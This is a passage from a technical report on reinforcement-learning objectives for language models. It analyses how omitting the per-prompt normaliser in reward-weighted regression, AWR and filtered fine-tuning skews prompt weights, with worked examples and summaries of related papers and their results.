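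4. Solve for the best policy in each state, π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp((R(s,a) − V(s))/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the average of the exponential over actions from μ.
5. Fit a neural network to π* by minimising KL(π* ‖ π), averaged over states.

The normaliser disappears in the fifth step. In Appendix A, equation 38 is the average KL divergence with the formula for π* written out, including the factor 1/Z(s). Equation 39 is

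argmax_π E_s E_{a∼μ}[ log π(a|s) exp((R(s,a) − V(s))/β) ]

An equals sign joins the two, but the correct result of the substitution is

argmax_π E_s E_{a∼μ}[ (1/Z(s)) log π(a|s) exp((R(s,a) − V(s))/β) ]

The main text makes the same jump from equation 9 to equation 10. The equality holds if the policy can fit every state independently, or if Z(s) is the same in every state. A neural network that shares parameters across states satisfies the first condition only approximately, and the derivation does not ensure the second.

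The baseline V(s) affects AWR's loss only because the factor 1/Z(s) is missing. Subtracting V(s) leaves π* unchanged because it cancels when Z(s) normalises the weights, as Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026) also point out in *FERPO*. If AWR had kept 1/Z(s), its weights would be the same with any baseline or none.

### A KL divergence weighted by Z

To see what the omission does, return to prompts and responses and write the unnormalised loss as

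L̃(θ) = −Σ_x d(x) Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x)

where d(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the training set. By the definition of the tilted target, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = Z(x) π*(y|x). Substituting this gives

L̃(θ) = −Σ_x d(x) Z(x) Σ_y π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x)

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is KL(π* ‖ π_θ) plus the entropy of π*, and the entropy does not involve θ. Therefore

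L̃(θ) = Σ_x d(x) Z(x) KL(π*(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x)) + constant

The weights Z(x) therefore change the solution only when the model cannot match all the targets at once. They also affect the result if training stops early, because prompts with a large Z(x) contribute larger gradients.

Suppose, as an extreme case of shared parameters, that the model must have the same success rate s on prompts A and B but can otherwise match the targets. The loss is lowest when s is the weighted average of the target success rates, which are 0.967 for A and 0.451 for B. With the normaliser, both prompts have weight 1 and s = 0.709. Without it, A has weight 6.11, B has weight 1.64, and s = 0.858. Leaving out the normaliser therefore reduces the KL divergence on A from 0.23 to 0.07 and raises it on B from 0.14 to 0.45.

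A policy that fits the targets worse can still score higher on the original objective J(π), which is reward minus the KL penalty. Averaged over the two prompts, J is 0.438 at s = 0.709, the normalised loss's solution, and 0.460 at s = 0.858, the unnormalised loss's solution. Its maximum is 0.461, at s = 0.831. The unnormalised loss can do better here because maximising J minimises the reverse KL, while both versions of the weighted loss use the forward KL.

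That success depends on how the rewards happen to be scaled. Adding 1 to the reward of every response to prompt B leaves the tilted target unchanged but multiplies the weight of prompt B by 7.39. The shared success rate then falls from 0.858 to 0.624, and the average J, measured with the original rewards, falls to 0.400. Reward models trained on comparisons within a prompt can have this problem because their scores may have no common scale across prompts.

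### What the mean baseline repairs

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes this dependence on constants. It also removes the extra weight that RWR gives to easy prompts. If the model always succeeds on one prompt and always fails on another, RWR at β = 0.5 gives the first 7.39 times the weight of the second, even though neither has better and worse responses to choose between. With the mean baseline, both have weight 1.

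In general, a baseline b(x) changes the prompt weight from Z(x) to

Z(x) exp(−b(x)/β) = exp((V*(x) − b(x))/β)

where V*(x) is the soft value. In the example at β = 0.5, the mean rewards are 0.8 and 0.1, and the remaining weights are 1.23 for A and 1.34 for B. The ratio A:B falls from 3.7 to 0.92, and the shared success rate becomes 0.698, close to the 0.709 that exact normalisation gives.

At β = 0.1 the same baseline makes the imbalance far worse. The mean baseline gives B about 137 times the weight of A, whereas A has 8 times the weight of B without a baseline. A success on prompt B lies 0.9 above the mean, so its weight is e⁹ ≈ 8,100, while a success on A lies only 0.2 above the mean and has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4. Out of 100 responses to each prompt, the 10 successes on B have a total weight of about 81,000 and the 80 successes on A about 590.

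At this temperature both target success rates exceed 0.999, so even a model with the same success rate for both prompts would fit them well. The imbalance affects everything else that the prompts share. If the best style of answer differs between them and the model has to compromise, B almost entirely determines the style it learns.

An expansion in powers of 1/β shows what the mean leaves behind. Let m be the mean reward for a prompt and σ² its variance over reference responses. The remaining weight is the average of exp((r − m)/β). The constant term of the expansion is 1, the linear term averages to zero, and the quadratic term averages to σ²/(2β²), so

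remaining weight ≈ exp(σ²/(2β²))

This is exact when the rewards follow a normal distribution. At β = 0.5, a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 has a weight of 7.4, compared with 1.6 for a standard deviation of 0.5. Halving β to 0.25 raises the ratio of the two weights from 4.5 to about 400. AWR therefore gives more weight to prompts on which the reference policy's quality varies widely.

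The approximation is accurate only when rewards vary little compared with β. For a pass/fail reward the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 on A and 0.09 on B. At β = 0.5 the formula gives weights of 1.38 on A and 1.20 on B, the reverse of their exact order. Adding the next term in the exponent, the third central moment divided by 6β³, corrects most of the error. This term is negative on A, where failures are rare, and positive on B, where successes are rare.

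The remaining weight, exp((V*(x) − b(x))/β), is the same for all prompts only if b(x) and V*(x) differ by the same constant on every prompt. The mean reward equals V*(x) only when every response to the prompt has the same reward. AWR replaced the REPS value function with the mean return, which made the algorithm simpler but removed the baseline that would have cancelled the normaliser.

The experiments in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* nevertheless show that the complete method works much better than RWR on simulated locomotion. The next table gives final returns averaged over five runs and includes soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong reinforcement learning algorithm, for comparison.

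| Task | RWR | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 2,769 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |

Besides adding a baseline to RWR, AWR reuses data from earlier policies and reduces the noise in its return estimates by combining observed rewards with predictions from V. In ablations that removed one component at a time, the baseline and the reuse of old data mattered most. These ablations support using a mean baseline rather than none, but they did not test a soft-value baseline.

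### Clipped weights and noisy returns

Exponential weights can become so large that a few samples destabilise training. AWR therefore caps each weight at 20. Its experiments use β = 0.05, so the cap applies to every action whose advantage exceeds 0.05 × log 20 ≈ 0.15.

Capping the weight is equivalent to capping the reward at m + β log 20 before exponentiating, where m is the prompt's mean, and it acts much like an acceptance bound that is too low in rejection sampling. At β = 0.1, the reward cap is 1.1 on prompt A, where it changes nothing. On prompt B, it reduces the reward for a success to 0.4, which lowers the success rate that the model learns to imitate from 0.9996 to 0.86. An uncapped tilt with β ≈ 0.25 would give the same rate.

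Clipping changes the prompt weights too:

| Weight on each sample | A:B at β = 0.5 | A:B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β) | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| exp((r − m)/β) | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| exp((r − m)/β), at most 20 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| exp((r − V*)/β) | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, B would have a far larger weight than A without the cap, but A has the larger weight with it. At AWR's own setting of β = 0.05, B would have about 150,000 times the weight of A without the cap, while A has 7.5 times the weight of B with it. The cap thus prevents the worst imbalance, but it also weakens the tilt on prompts where success is rare.

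Clipping may also have affected the test of the baseline. If the version without a baseline used the same cap and the same β, every action with a return above 0.15 would have received the same weight, and training would have been close to plain imitation. Some of the harm from removing the baseline could then be due to clipping.

Random outcomes also move AWR away from its target. The derivation requires an action's expected return in the exponent, but AWR uses an estimate from a single trajectory. Because the exponential is convex, noise in this estimate raises the average weight. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation s multiplies it by exp(s²/(2β²)), which is 7.4 when s = 2β. If the noise is equal for every action in a state, this factor cancels and the target within that state is unchanged. If some actions have more variable outcomes than others, AWR favours them even when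 their expected returns are the same. The AWR paper acknowledges this bias and reports that the estimator worked well in practice. A language model trained this way on scores from an inconsistent judge would have the same problem.

### One response per prompt

The Z-weighted identity averages over many responses to each prompt, but many datasets contain only one per prompt. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) analyses AWR in this case, which is common in robotics because a camera image or a set of joint positions almost never repeats exactly. If each state in the data has a single action, a policy that can fit every state separately minimises AWR's loss by giving that action probability 1, regardless of the action's weight. AWR therefore copies the data, including its mistakes.

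When a dataset has one response per prompt, the weights can influence the policy only through shared parameters. A model that treats two similar prompts alike will give more probability to the response with the higher weight. Learning from the rewards therefore depends on the same parameter sharing that causes the bias from a missing Z(x). Dividing each weight by the total for its prompt would not help, because every weight would become 1.

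Kozakowski and colleagues tested how much AWR learns through generalisation with a small game called BitFlip. A state consists of N bits and a step counter, and the player makes five moves, each flipping one bit. Turning a 0 into a 1 gains a point and the reverse loses one, so the best possible score is 5. AWR's performance began to fall at N = 8, with 1,280 states, and for N between 20 and 30 it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. Their method, QWR, samples several actions in each state and scores them with a learned model of returns. It still performed well at N = 30, with about five billion states.

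Supervised fine-tuning of language models often uses one demonstration per prompt as well. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the RWR framework to it, with a reward of 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for anything else. They show that ordinary fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. They then analyse dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the log-likelihood of each demonstration by the model's current probability of producing it. When each prompt has one demonstration, weights on whole responses only change the relative importance of prompts.

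Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT gives a tighter bound, but they also find a feedback loop in which demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability get more weight, which raises their probability further, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Their remedy, ASFT, adds a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after training on 10,000 examples, for LLaMA-2-7B on three medical benchmarks and Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematical ones.

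| Method | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 28.8 |

DFT greatly improved results in mathematics but worsened them in medicine. The KL penalty helped little on its own, but combining it with DFT's weights turned the decline in medicine into a large gain. These results fit the feedback-loop explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of weighting prompts because the implementation distributes the weights over individual tokens.

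### AWAC's test of the normaliser

AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic; Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) fits its policy with the same exponential weights as AWR, but takes the advantages from a learned function that predicts the current policy's return after any action. It trains first on existing data and then continues with new experience. Nair and colleagues note that earlier papers generally dropped Z(s) without justification, so they compared versions of AWAC with and without it.

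The three tasks require a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen to a given orientation, unlatch and open a door, or pick up a ball and move it to a target. The initial data for each task were 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. The next table shows success rates after fine-tuning for 800,000 steps on the first two tasks and 4 million on the third.

| Task | Weights divided by an estimate of Z(s) | Z(s) omitted |
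|---|---|---|
| Pen | 84% | 98% |
| Door | 0% | 95% |
| Ball | 0% | 54% |

The estimate used only 10 sampled actions per state, and Nair and colleagues suggest that its errors outweighed the benefit of normalising. This is plausible because, at their temperature of 0.3, a one-point difference in advantage changes the exponential by a factor of 28, so a single sampled action can determine most of the estimate.

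The estimate of the normaliser also has an error that more samples would not remove. The target is the data policy multiplied by exponential weights, so its normaliser is the average of those weights over actions from the data policy. Nair and colleagues instead averaged over actions from the policy in training, which gives the same result only while the two policies agree. Averaging over the data policy is difficult because AWAC deliberately avoids modelling it, and a stored dataset usually contains only one of its actions for each state.

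In the running example, suppose the model has reached the tilted target at β = 0.5 while the data still come from the reference policy. The average of exp(r/β) under the model is 7.18 on prompt A and 3.88 on prompt B, whereas the correct values are 6.11 and 1.64. Dividing by the model's averages gives A 2.0 times the weight of B. Omitting the normaliser and subtracting the model's mean reward, as AWAC normally does, gives a ratio of 1.3. Dividing by the model's average can therefore be worse than omitting the normaliser, even if that average is estimated perfectly. The test is good evidence against this estimator, but it does not show that the correct normaliser would do harm.

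Nair and colleagues also defend omitting Z(s) on more general grounds. Z(s) changes only the relative weight of states, not the preference among actions within a state. The states in the data already differ from those the trained policy will visit, so there is little reason to preserve their exact proportions. They add that a sufficiently expressive policy should not be very sensitive to small or moderate differences in weight.

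The first part of this defence is weaker for language models that answer single prompts. The model's answers do not determine which prompts arrive, so a developer can choose a mix of training prompts that resembles actual use. Unequal weights then move training away from that mix. The second part depends on how large the differences are. A ratio of 0.92 is unlikely to matter, but a ratio of 137 probably will, and changing only β in the example produces both.

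Later work in robot control shows that normalising within each state can work. Sanokowski and colleagues sample several actions per state from the policy that collected the data and divide each weight by the sum of the weights for that state, so no weight can exceed 1. Their method matched or slightly exceeded a leading algorithm on two of three sets of simulated tasks and fell somewhat short on the third. They did not test the method without the normaliser, so how much the normaliser contributed is unknown.

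## Filtered fine-tuning and its weighting of easy prompts

Filtered fine-tuning draws responses from the reference policy, discards the incorrect ones and trains on the rest with equal weight. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Because every weight is zero or one, there are no exponential weights to clip and no temperature to choose. The loss still omits the normaliser, which for a pass/fail filter is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt.

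### The reference policy conditioned on success

To see why, take the weights exp(r/β) for a pass/fail reward and multiply them all by exp(−1/β), which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. A correct response then has weight 1, and an incorrect one has weight exp(−1/β), which vanishes as β → 0. The average weight over reference responses tends to the success rate p(x), and the tilted target tends to

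π₊(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / p(x) if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

This is the reference policy conditioned on success. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p(x)), which is 0.22 on prompt A and 2.30 on prompt B.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this policy also achieves the largest first-order improvement in success rate within a certain chi-squared divergence of the reference policy, where the divergence is the variance of the probability ratio π₊/π_ref. The limit on the divergence depends only on how much the reference policy's choices affect its chance of success, so nobody has to choose it. If we treat a whole response as one choice, the divergence and the relative gain in success rate both equal (1 − p)/p. That is 0.25 on prompt A, where success rises from 80% to 100%, and 9 on prompt B.

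Russo concludes that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate and that, when it fails, it barely changes the policy. In one example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy initially picks each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always taking the better action would give 50.5%. A noisy grader would slow filtered fine-tuning in the same way. These guarantees apply to the exact conditioned policy, which a trained model only approximates.

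### Fixed draws or fixed acceptances

If the trainer draws the same number of responses to every prompt and keeps all the correct ones, each prompt supplies examples in proportion to p(x). With 100 draws per prompt, A supplies 80 examples and B 10, so A has 8 times the weight of B. The resulting objective is the Z-weighted KL divergence from the previous section, with p(x) in place of Z(x). If the trainer instead keeps drawing until each prompt has 40 correct responses, the weights are equal, but A needs 50 draws on average and B needs 400.

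The two procedures improve different objectives. For a model π_θ with success rate p_θ(x),

∇p_θ(x) = Σ_{correct y} ∇π_θ(y|x) = p_θ(x) · E[∇log π_θ(y|x) | y correct]

The expectation on the right is the average supervised gradient from a correct response. Dividing by p_θ(x) shows that it equals ∇log p_θ(x). The first training step therefore raises the average of log p(x) over prompts if they are weighted equally, and the average of p(x), the ordinary success rate, if they are weighted in proportion to p(x). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show the equal-weight result for a trainer who samples until a set number of correct answers appears. They also show that drawing a fixed number of samples and skipping prompts that yield no correct answer corresponds to another function of the success rate.

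The extra weight on easy prompts is therefore not always a mistake. Suppose that every correct response to A uses one method, every correct response to B uses another, and the model's probability of choosing each method is the same on both prompts. With fixed draws, the model learns to succeed 89% of the time on A and 11% on B. With fixed acceptances, it succeeds half the time on each. The average success rate is 50% either way, but the average log success rate is −1.16 with fixed draws and −0.69 with fixed acceptances. Equal weighting spreads success more evenly, but whether that is useful depends on the model's purpose.

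The same way of counting examples per prompt works for other selection rules. The next table gives the expected number of training examples from 32 draws, except in the last row.

| Rule | Examples from A | Examples from B | A:B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct response | 25.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Keep at most 10 correct responses | 10.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Keep at most 3 correct responses | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
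| Exact rejection sampling, β = 0.5 | 26.5 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Best of each batch of four | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Best of each batch of four, if correct | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Draw until 10 responses are correct | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

With best-of-four selection, about five of the eight winners on prompt B are wrong. Removing them brings back the imbalance in a milder form.

Some self-training methods, including ReST-EM, cap the number of correct responses each prompt can contribute. A cap removes responses from easy prompts without adding any to hard ones. It equalises the weights only among prompts that reach it, so a low cap balances the data better but discards more correct responses.

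A single reward threshold for all prompts gives each prompt a weight equal to the share of its responses that pass. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 on one prompt and −1 on another. A threshold of 1 keeps 15.9% of responses to the first and 2.3% of responses to the second, a ratio of 7. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the ratio to 17. With a learned reward model, these ratios may reflect differences in reward scale rather than difficulty. Keeping the top quarter of responses to each prompt avoids this problem by giving every prompt the same weight.

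### DART-Math: sampling more on hard problems

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. To build that part, MetaMathQA's creators sampled new solutions to the problems in MATH and kept those with the right final answer. The hardest of MATH's five levels has the most problems, but 51.1% of them had no new solution in the filtered data, and the level made up only 10.5% of all the samples.

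The missing solutions were not out of reach. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 90% of a set of MATH test problems at least once in just over 100 attempts, and more than 99% with enough attempts. They therefore used it to build two datasets of about 590,000 examples each from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K:

- "Uniform" samples until each problem has 40 correct solutions.
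- "Prop2Diff" makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the failure rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem.

Uniform would give prompts like A and B equal weight. Prop2Diff would give B 4.5 times the weight of A, because B's failure rate is 90% and A's is 20%.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each dataset. Their baseline was an equally large dataset from the same generator, with a fixed number of draws per problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH test set and average accuracy over six mathematical benchmarks.

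| Model | MATH: fixed draws | MATH: Uniform | MATH: Prop2Diff | Average: fixed draws | Average: Uniform | Average: Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two smaller general-purpose models gained most. Tong and colleagues suggest that the other two had already learned most of what they could from these problems. Prop2Diff had the highest average for all four models, which is some evidence against stopping at equal weights. But it slightly lowered accuracy on easy problems, from 82.3% to 81.1% on GSM8K for Mistral-7B and from 81.7% to 81.1% for Llama3-8B.

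These results don't isolate the effect of prompt weights, because a larger quota also brings more varied solutions to hard problems. Copying each existing solution several times would change only the weights, and might help less. Tong and colleagues also showed that covering the missed problems isn't enough. When they added one correct solution for each problem the fixed-draw dataset had missed, accuracy on MATH barely changed.

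The additional sampling takes a lot of compute. Under Uniform, over 90% of problems reached their full quota with a limit of 2,048 attempts per problem, which took about 5 million samples. Reaching the same share under Prop2Diff took a limit of at least 8,000 attempts and more than 15 million samples. To go above 95%, Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples in total, which took 160 GPU-days. They point out that developers can reuse the resulting data for many models.

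### Dividing by successes instead of draws

A trainer can also change the weights without drawing more samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained generates fresh responses at every step. Suppose K of the N responses to a prompt are correct. With a pass/fail reward, REINFORCE sums the gradients ∇log π_θ(y|x) of the correct responses and divides by N. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides the same sum by K and skips the prompt if K = 0.

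This small change gives a different objective. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the expected MaxRL update is the gradient of

J_N = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + … + (1−p)^N/N]

where p is the model's current success rate on the prompt. For N = 1 this is p − 1, so maximising it is the same as maximising the success rate. As N grows it approaches log p, since the sum is the start of the power series for the logarithm.

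If at least one response is correct, the average gradient of the correct ones has expected value ∇log p, by the identity above. At least one is correct with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, so the expected update is [1 − (1−p)^N] ∇log p. The gradient of J_N is [1 + (1−p) + … + (1−p)^(N−1)] ∇p, and summing this geometric series gives the same expression.

With two draws on prompt B, for example, both are wrong with probability 0.81, exactly one is correct with probability 0.18, and both are correct with probability 0.01. MaxRL gives the prompt a total weight of 1 whenever at least one draw is correct, so its average weight is 0.19. REINFORCE gives it a weight of one half for one correct draw and 1 for two, which averages 0.10. On prompt A, the averages are 0.96 for MaxRL and 0.80 for REINFORCE. The ratio of A's average weight to B's is therefore 5.1 for MaxRL and 8 for REINFORCE.

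| Draws per prompt | MaxRL weight of A | MaxRL weight of B | A:B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

The ratio for REINFORCE stays at 8 no matter how many responses the trainer draws, because extra draws only reduce noise. Under MaxRL, extra draws also move the objective closer to the average log success rate. Dividing by K has the same effect on the prompt weights in a stored, filtered dataset.

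Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact log-likelihood can be computed. With enough draws, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting accuracy. They then compared MaxRL with two standard algorithms, RLOO and GRPO. RLOO maximises the average success rate, and GRPO subtracts the mean from each prompt's rewards and divides by their standard deviation.

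On a task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 draws per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained with MaxRL learned more slowly at first, but it overtook the models trained with the other methods after about 30 passes through the data and finished with higher accuracy.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses sampled per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-attempt accuracy on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it also improved pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, over both the base model and the GRPO model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models for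 the same result.

All these runs drew new responses throughout training, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering a fixed dataset. They do suggest that prompt weights matter in practice.

### Other prompt weights

Neither theory nor experiment has shown that equal weighting is best. Davis and Recht note that the average log success rate is not a true maximum-likelihood objective if a prompt has several correct answers, and they doubt that the logarithm has a rigorous justification. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that the classical argument for maximum likelihood assumes that the population being estimated is fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the distribution of responses changes with the model. They argue that the best weights depend on the developer's goal.

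The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is k(1−p)^(k−1). For k = 64, this is 34 at a success rate of 1%, 0.08 at 10% and practically zero at 80%. A developer who will sample 64 answers and check them all should therefore care mostly about problems that the model almost never solves, but one who will show users a single answer has no such reason to favour hard problems.

Weights can also be chosen for speed of learning. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) model the success rate p as rising during training at a rate proportional to p(1−p)w(p), where w(p) is the weight on ∇p. They find the w, with a fixed total over the range of p, that reaches a target success rate soonest. If time is measured in updates, the best weight is 1/√(p(1−p)), which GRPO uses. If each update takes time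 proportional to 1/p, because successes are rare, the best weight is 1/(p√(1−p)). The model treats each prompt in isolation, so it leaves out the competition between prompts that makes weights matter in supervised training.

In their experiments, giving hard prompts more weight helped only when the model rarely succeeded at the start. A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on arithmetic puzzles rose from 2.5% to about 80% with this weighting, compared with 74% with GRPO and RLOO. On two mathematics datasets where the success rate started at 30% to 40%, the choice of weights made no meaningful difference.

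Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the family w(p) = p^(−γ), which includes ordinary reinforcement learning at γ = 0 and maximum likelihood at γ = 1. Larger values give hard prompts still more weight but make the updates noisier. When only one of 16 sampled responses succeeds, the estimator multiplies that response's gradient by 1/16 for γ = 0, 1 for γ = 1 and 8.5 for γ = 2. If the response reached the right answer by luck, γ = 2 would amplify a bad example. Zheng argues that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how readily each prompt improves and this noise, so γ = 1 is not necessarily optimal.

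The next table applies these rules to the report's example. The prompt weight, p·w(p), multiplies the average gradient of a correct response.

| Rule | w(p) | Prompt weights, A:B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 1 | 8.0 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 6.0 |
| Zheng, γ = 0.5 | 1/√p | 2.8 |
| Heckel and colleagues, counting draws | 1/(p√(1−p)) | 2.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 1.0 |
| Zheng, γ = 1.5 | 1/p^1.5 | 0.35 |

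Sun and colleagues object to all rules that depend on p alone. Early in training most success rates are close to zero, so such a rule can hardly distinguish a prompt the model can almost solve from a hopeless one. Their method, CurveRL, compares each prompt with the recent distribution of success rates. It gives more weight to prompts that rank low and to success rates that many prompts share. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 17.1% in single-attempt accuracy and 39.9% in pass@64 with CurveRL, compared with 16.9% and 37.7% with MaxRL, and 16.1% and 32.6% with GRPO. Most of the gain over MaxRL is therefore on problems the model rarely solves, which raise pass@64 more than single-attempt accuracy.

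### Prompts with no correct response

If every draw for a prompt fails, filtering leaves nothing to train on. No positive weight can restore the prompt, so dividing by K does not help. Drawing until one succeeds requires a limit on attempts, and even with a limit of 2,048, a problem with a 0.1% success rate yields no correct answer 13% of the time. Best-of-n keeps such prompts, but it trains the model on wrong answers for them.

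Reinforcement learning can also lower the probability of failed responses. Heckel and colleagues do this, and when they removed it from one of their methods, training on the arithmetic puzzles became less stable and the final result was worse. On GSM8K, however, they had to switch it off for the first 50 to 100 steps because failed prompts would have dominated the updates. Tajwar and colleagues found that skipping failed prompts worked better throughout. In the theory of MaxRL, skipping them only shortens the series for log p from N terms to N − 1, so the disagreement probably comes more from noise and training settings than from the objective.

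### Filters and graded weights

A filter gives equal weight to every response that passes. This loses no information when the reward is pass/fail, but with a graded reward a barely acceptable response counts as much as an excellent one. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with reward weighting on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before generating an image. They generated 357,300 samples from about 3,500 prompts, and a second model scored each image between 0 and 1 for how well it matched its prompt.

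The filter kept the 57% of samples that scored at least 0.5. The alternative, reward-weighted regression, gave each sample a weight of exp(5z), where z is the number of standard deviations its score was above the mean for the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues applied these weights to the text loss, the image loss or both.

| Training | GenEval (objects) | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | WISE (knowledge) | OneIG-Bench (rendering text) |
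|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 |
| Filter at 0.5 | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Weights on the text loss only | 0.79 | 83.84 | 0.69 | 0.057 |
| Weights on both losses | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 |

Weighting both losses beat the filter on every benchmark, most clearly on rendering text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains come from how training applies the reward and not from filtering alone. But the weighted run also had a much larger image loss than the filtered run, because the weights averaged 73.9 and the loss was not divided by their sum, although gradient clipping limited the effect. The weighted run's warm-up was also half as long. The run that weighted only the text loss had neither difference, and it clearly beat the filter only on rendering text.

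The filter was also less selective than the weighting. It kept 57% of the samples, while the total weight was equivalent to giving 28% of the samples the maximum weight of 262 and the rest zero. A threshold that kept only 28% might have done better, particularly since the scoring model often gives incorrect images high scores. In a separate set of images labelled by an object detector, more than half of the incorrect ones scored above 0.5. Neither method corrected for differences between prompts, because the threshold, mean and standard deviation were the same for all prompts.

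A stricter threshold has its own risks. Russo shows that imitating only high-return behaviour can speed up improvement, but the threshold then defines a proxy goal that may conflict with the real one. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a single threshold provides no training signal for further improvement once the model passes it, while a very high threshold may leave almost nothing to learn from.

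They avoid choosing a threshold by extending MaxRL to every threshold between 0 and 1. At each threshold, the responses that score above it share one unit of credit equally, and a response's weight is its total credit over all thresholds. Three responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 get weights of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72. A filter at 0.4 that divides by the number of accepted responses would give them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The weights always add up to the highest reward in the batch, so each prompt counts in proportion to the reward of its best response. On a task that required locating items on a computer screen, a model trained this way needed 128 to 256 times fewer samples to match the pass@1024 of one trained with RLOO.

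## Ways to restore the per-prompt normaliser

The harm from a missing Z(x) depends on the loss. In weighted likelihood, 1/Z(x) multiplies the weight of every sample for a prompt, so a wrong value changes how much the prompt counts but not its target distribution. In regression, the trainer fits β log(π_θ/π_ref) to r − β log Z(x), so the normaliser is an offset in the regression target. If the offset is wrong, the probabilities needed to match the targets do not sum to 1, and this changes the learned policy.

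Suppose that a fully flexible model is fitted by regression over all reference responses at β = 0.5, with some offset b(x) subtracted from the reward. Minimising the squared error, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives these success rates:

| Offset b(x) | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.907 | 0.295 |
| Mean reward (0.8 and 0.1) | 0.961 | 0.345 |
| Soft value (0.905 and 0.247) | 0.967 | 0.451 |

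Weighted likelihood would give this model success rates of 0.967 and 0.451 with any of the three baselines.

Stored data contain only a few of the possible responses, so a model can often fit a wrong target by moving probability to or from responses outside the data. With an offset of zero on prompt B, the target probability of every stored response, correct or incorrect, is too high by a factor of Z = 1.64.

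The offset matters much less when the model generates its own training responses. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the model's own responses. The offset then drops out of the expected gradient and affects only the gradient's noise. It remains in the expected gradient when the responses come from any other policy.

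### Dividing by the prompt's own weights

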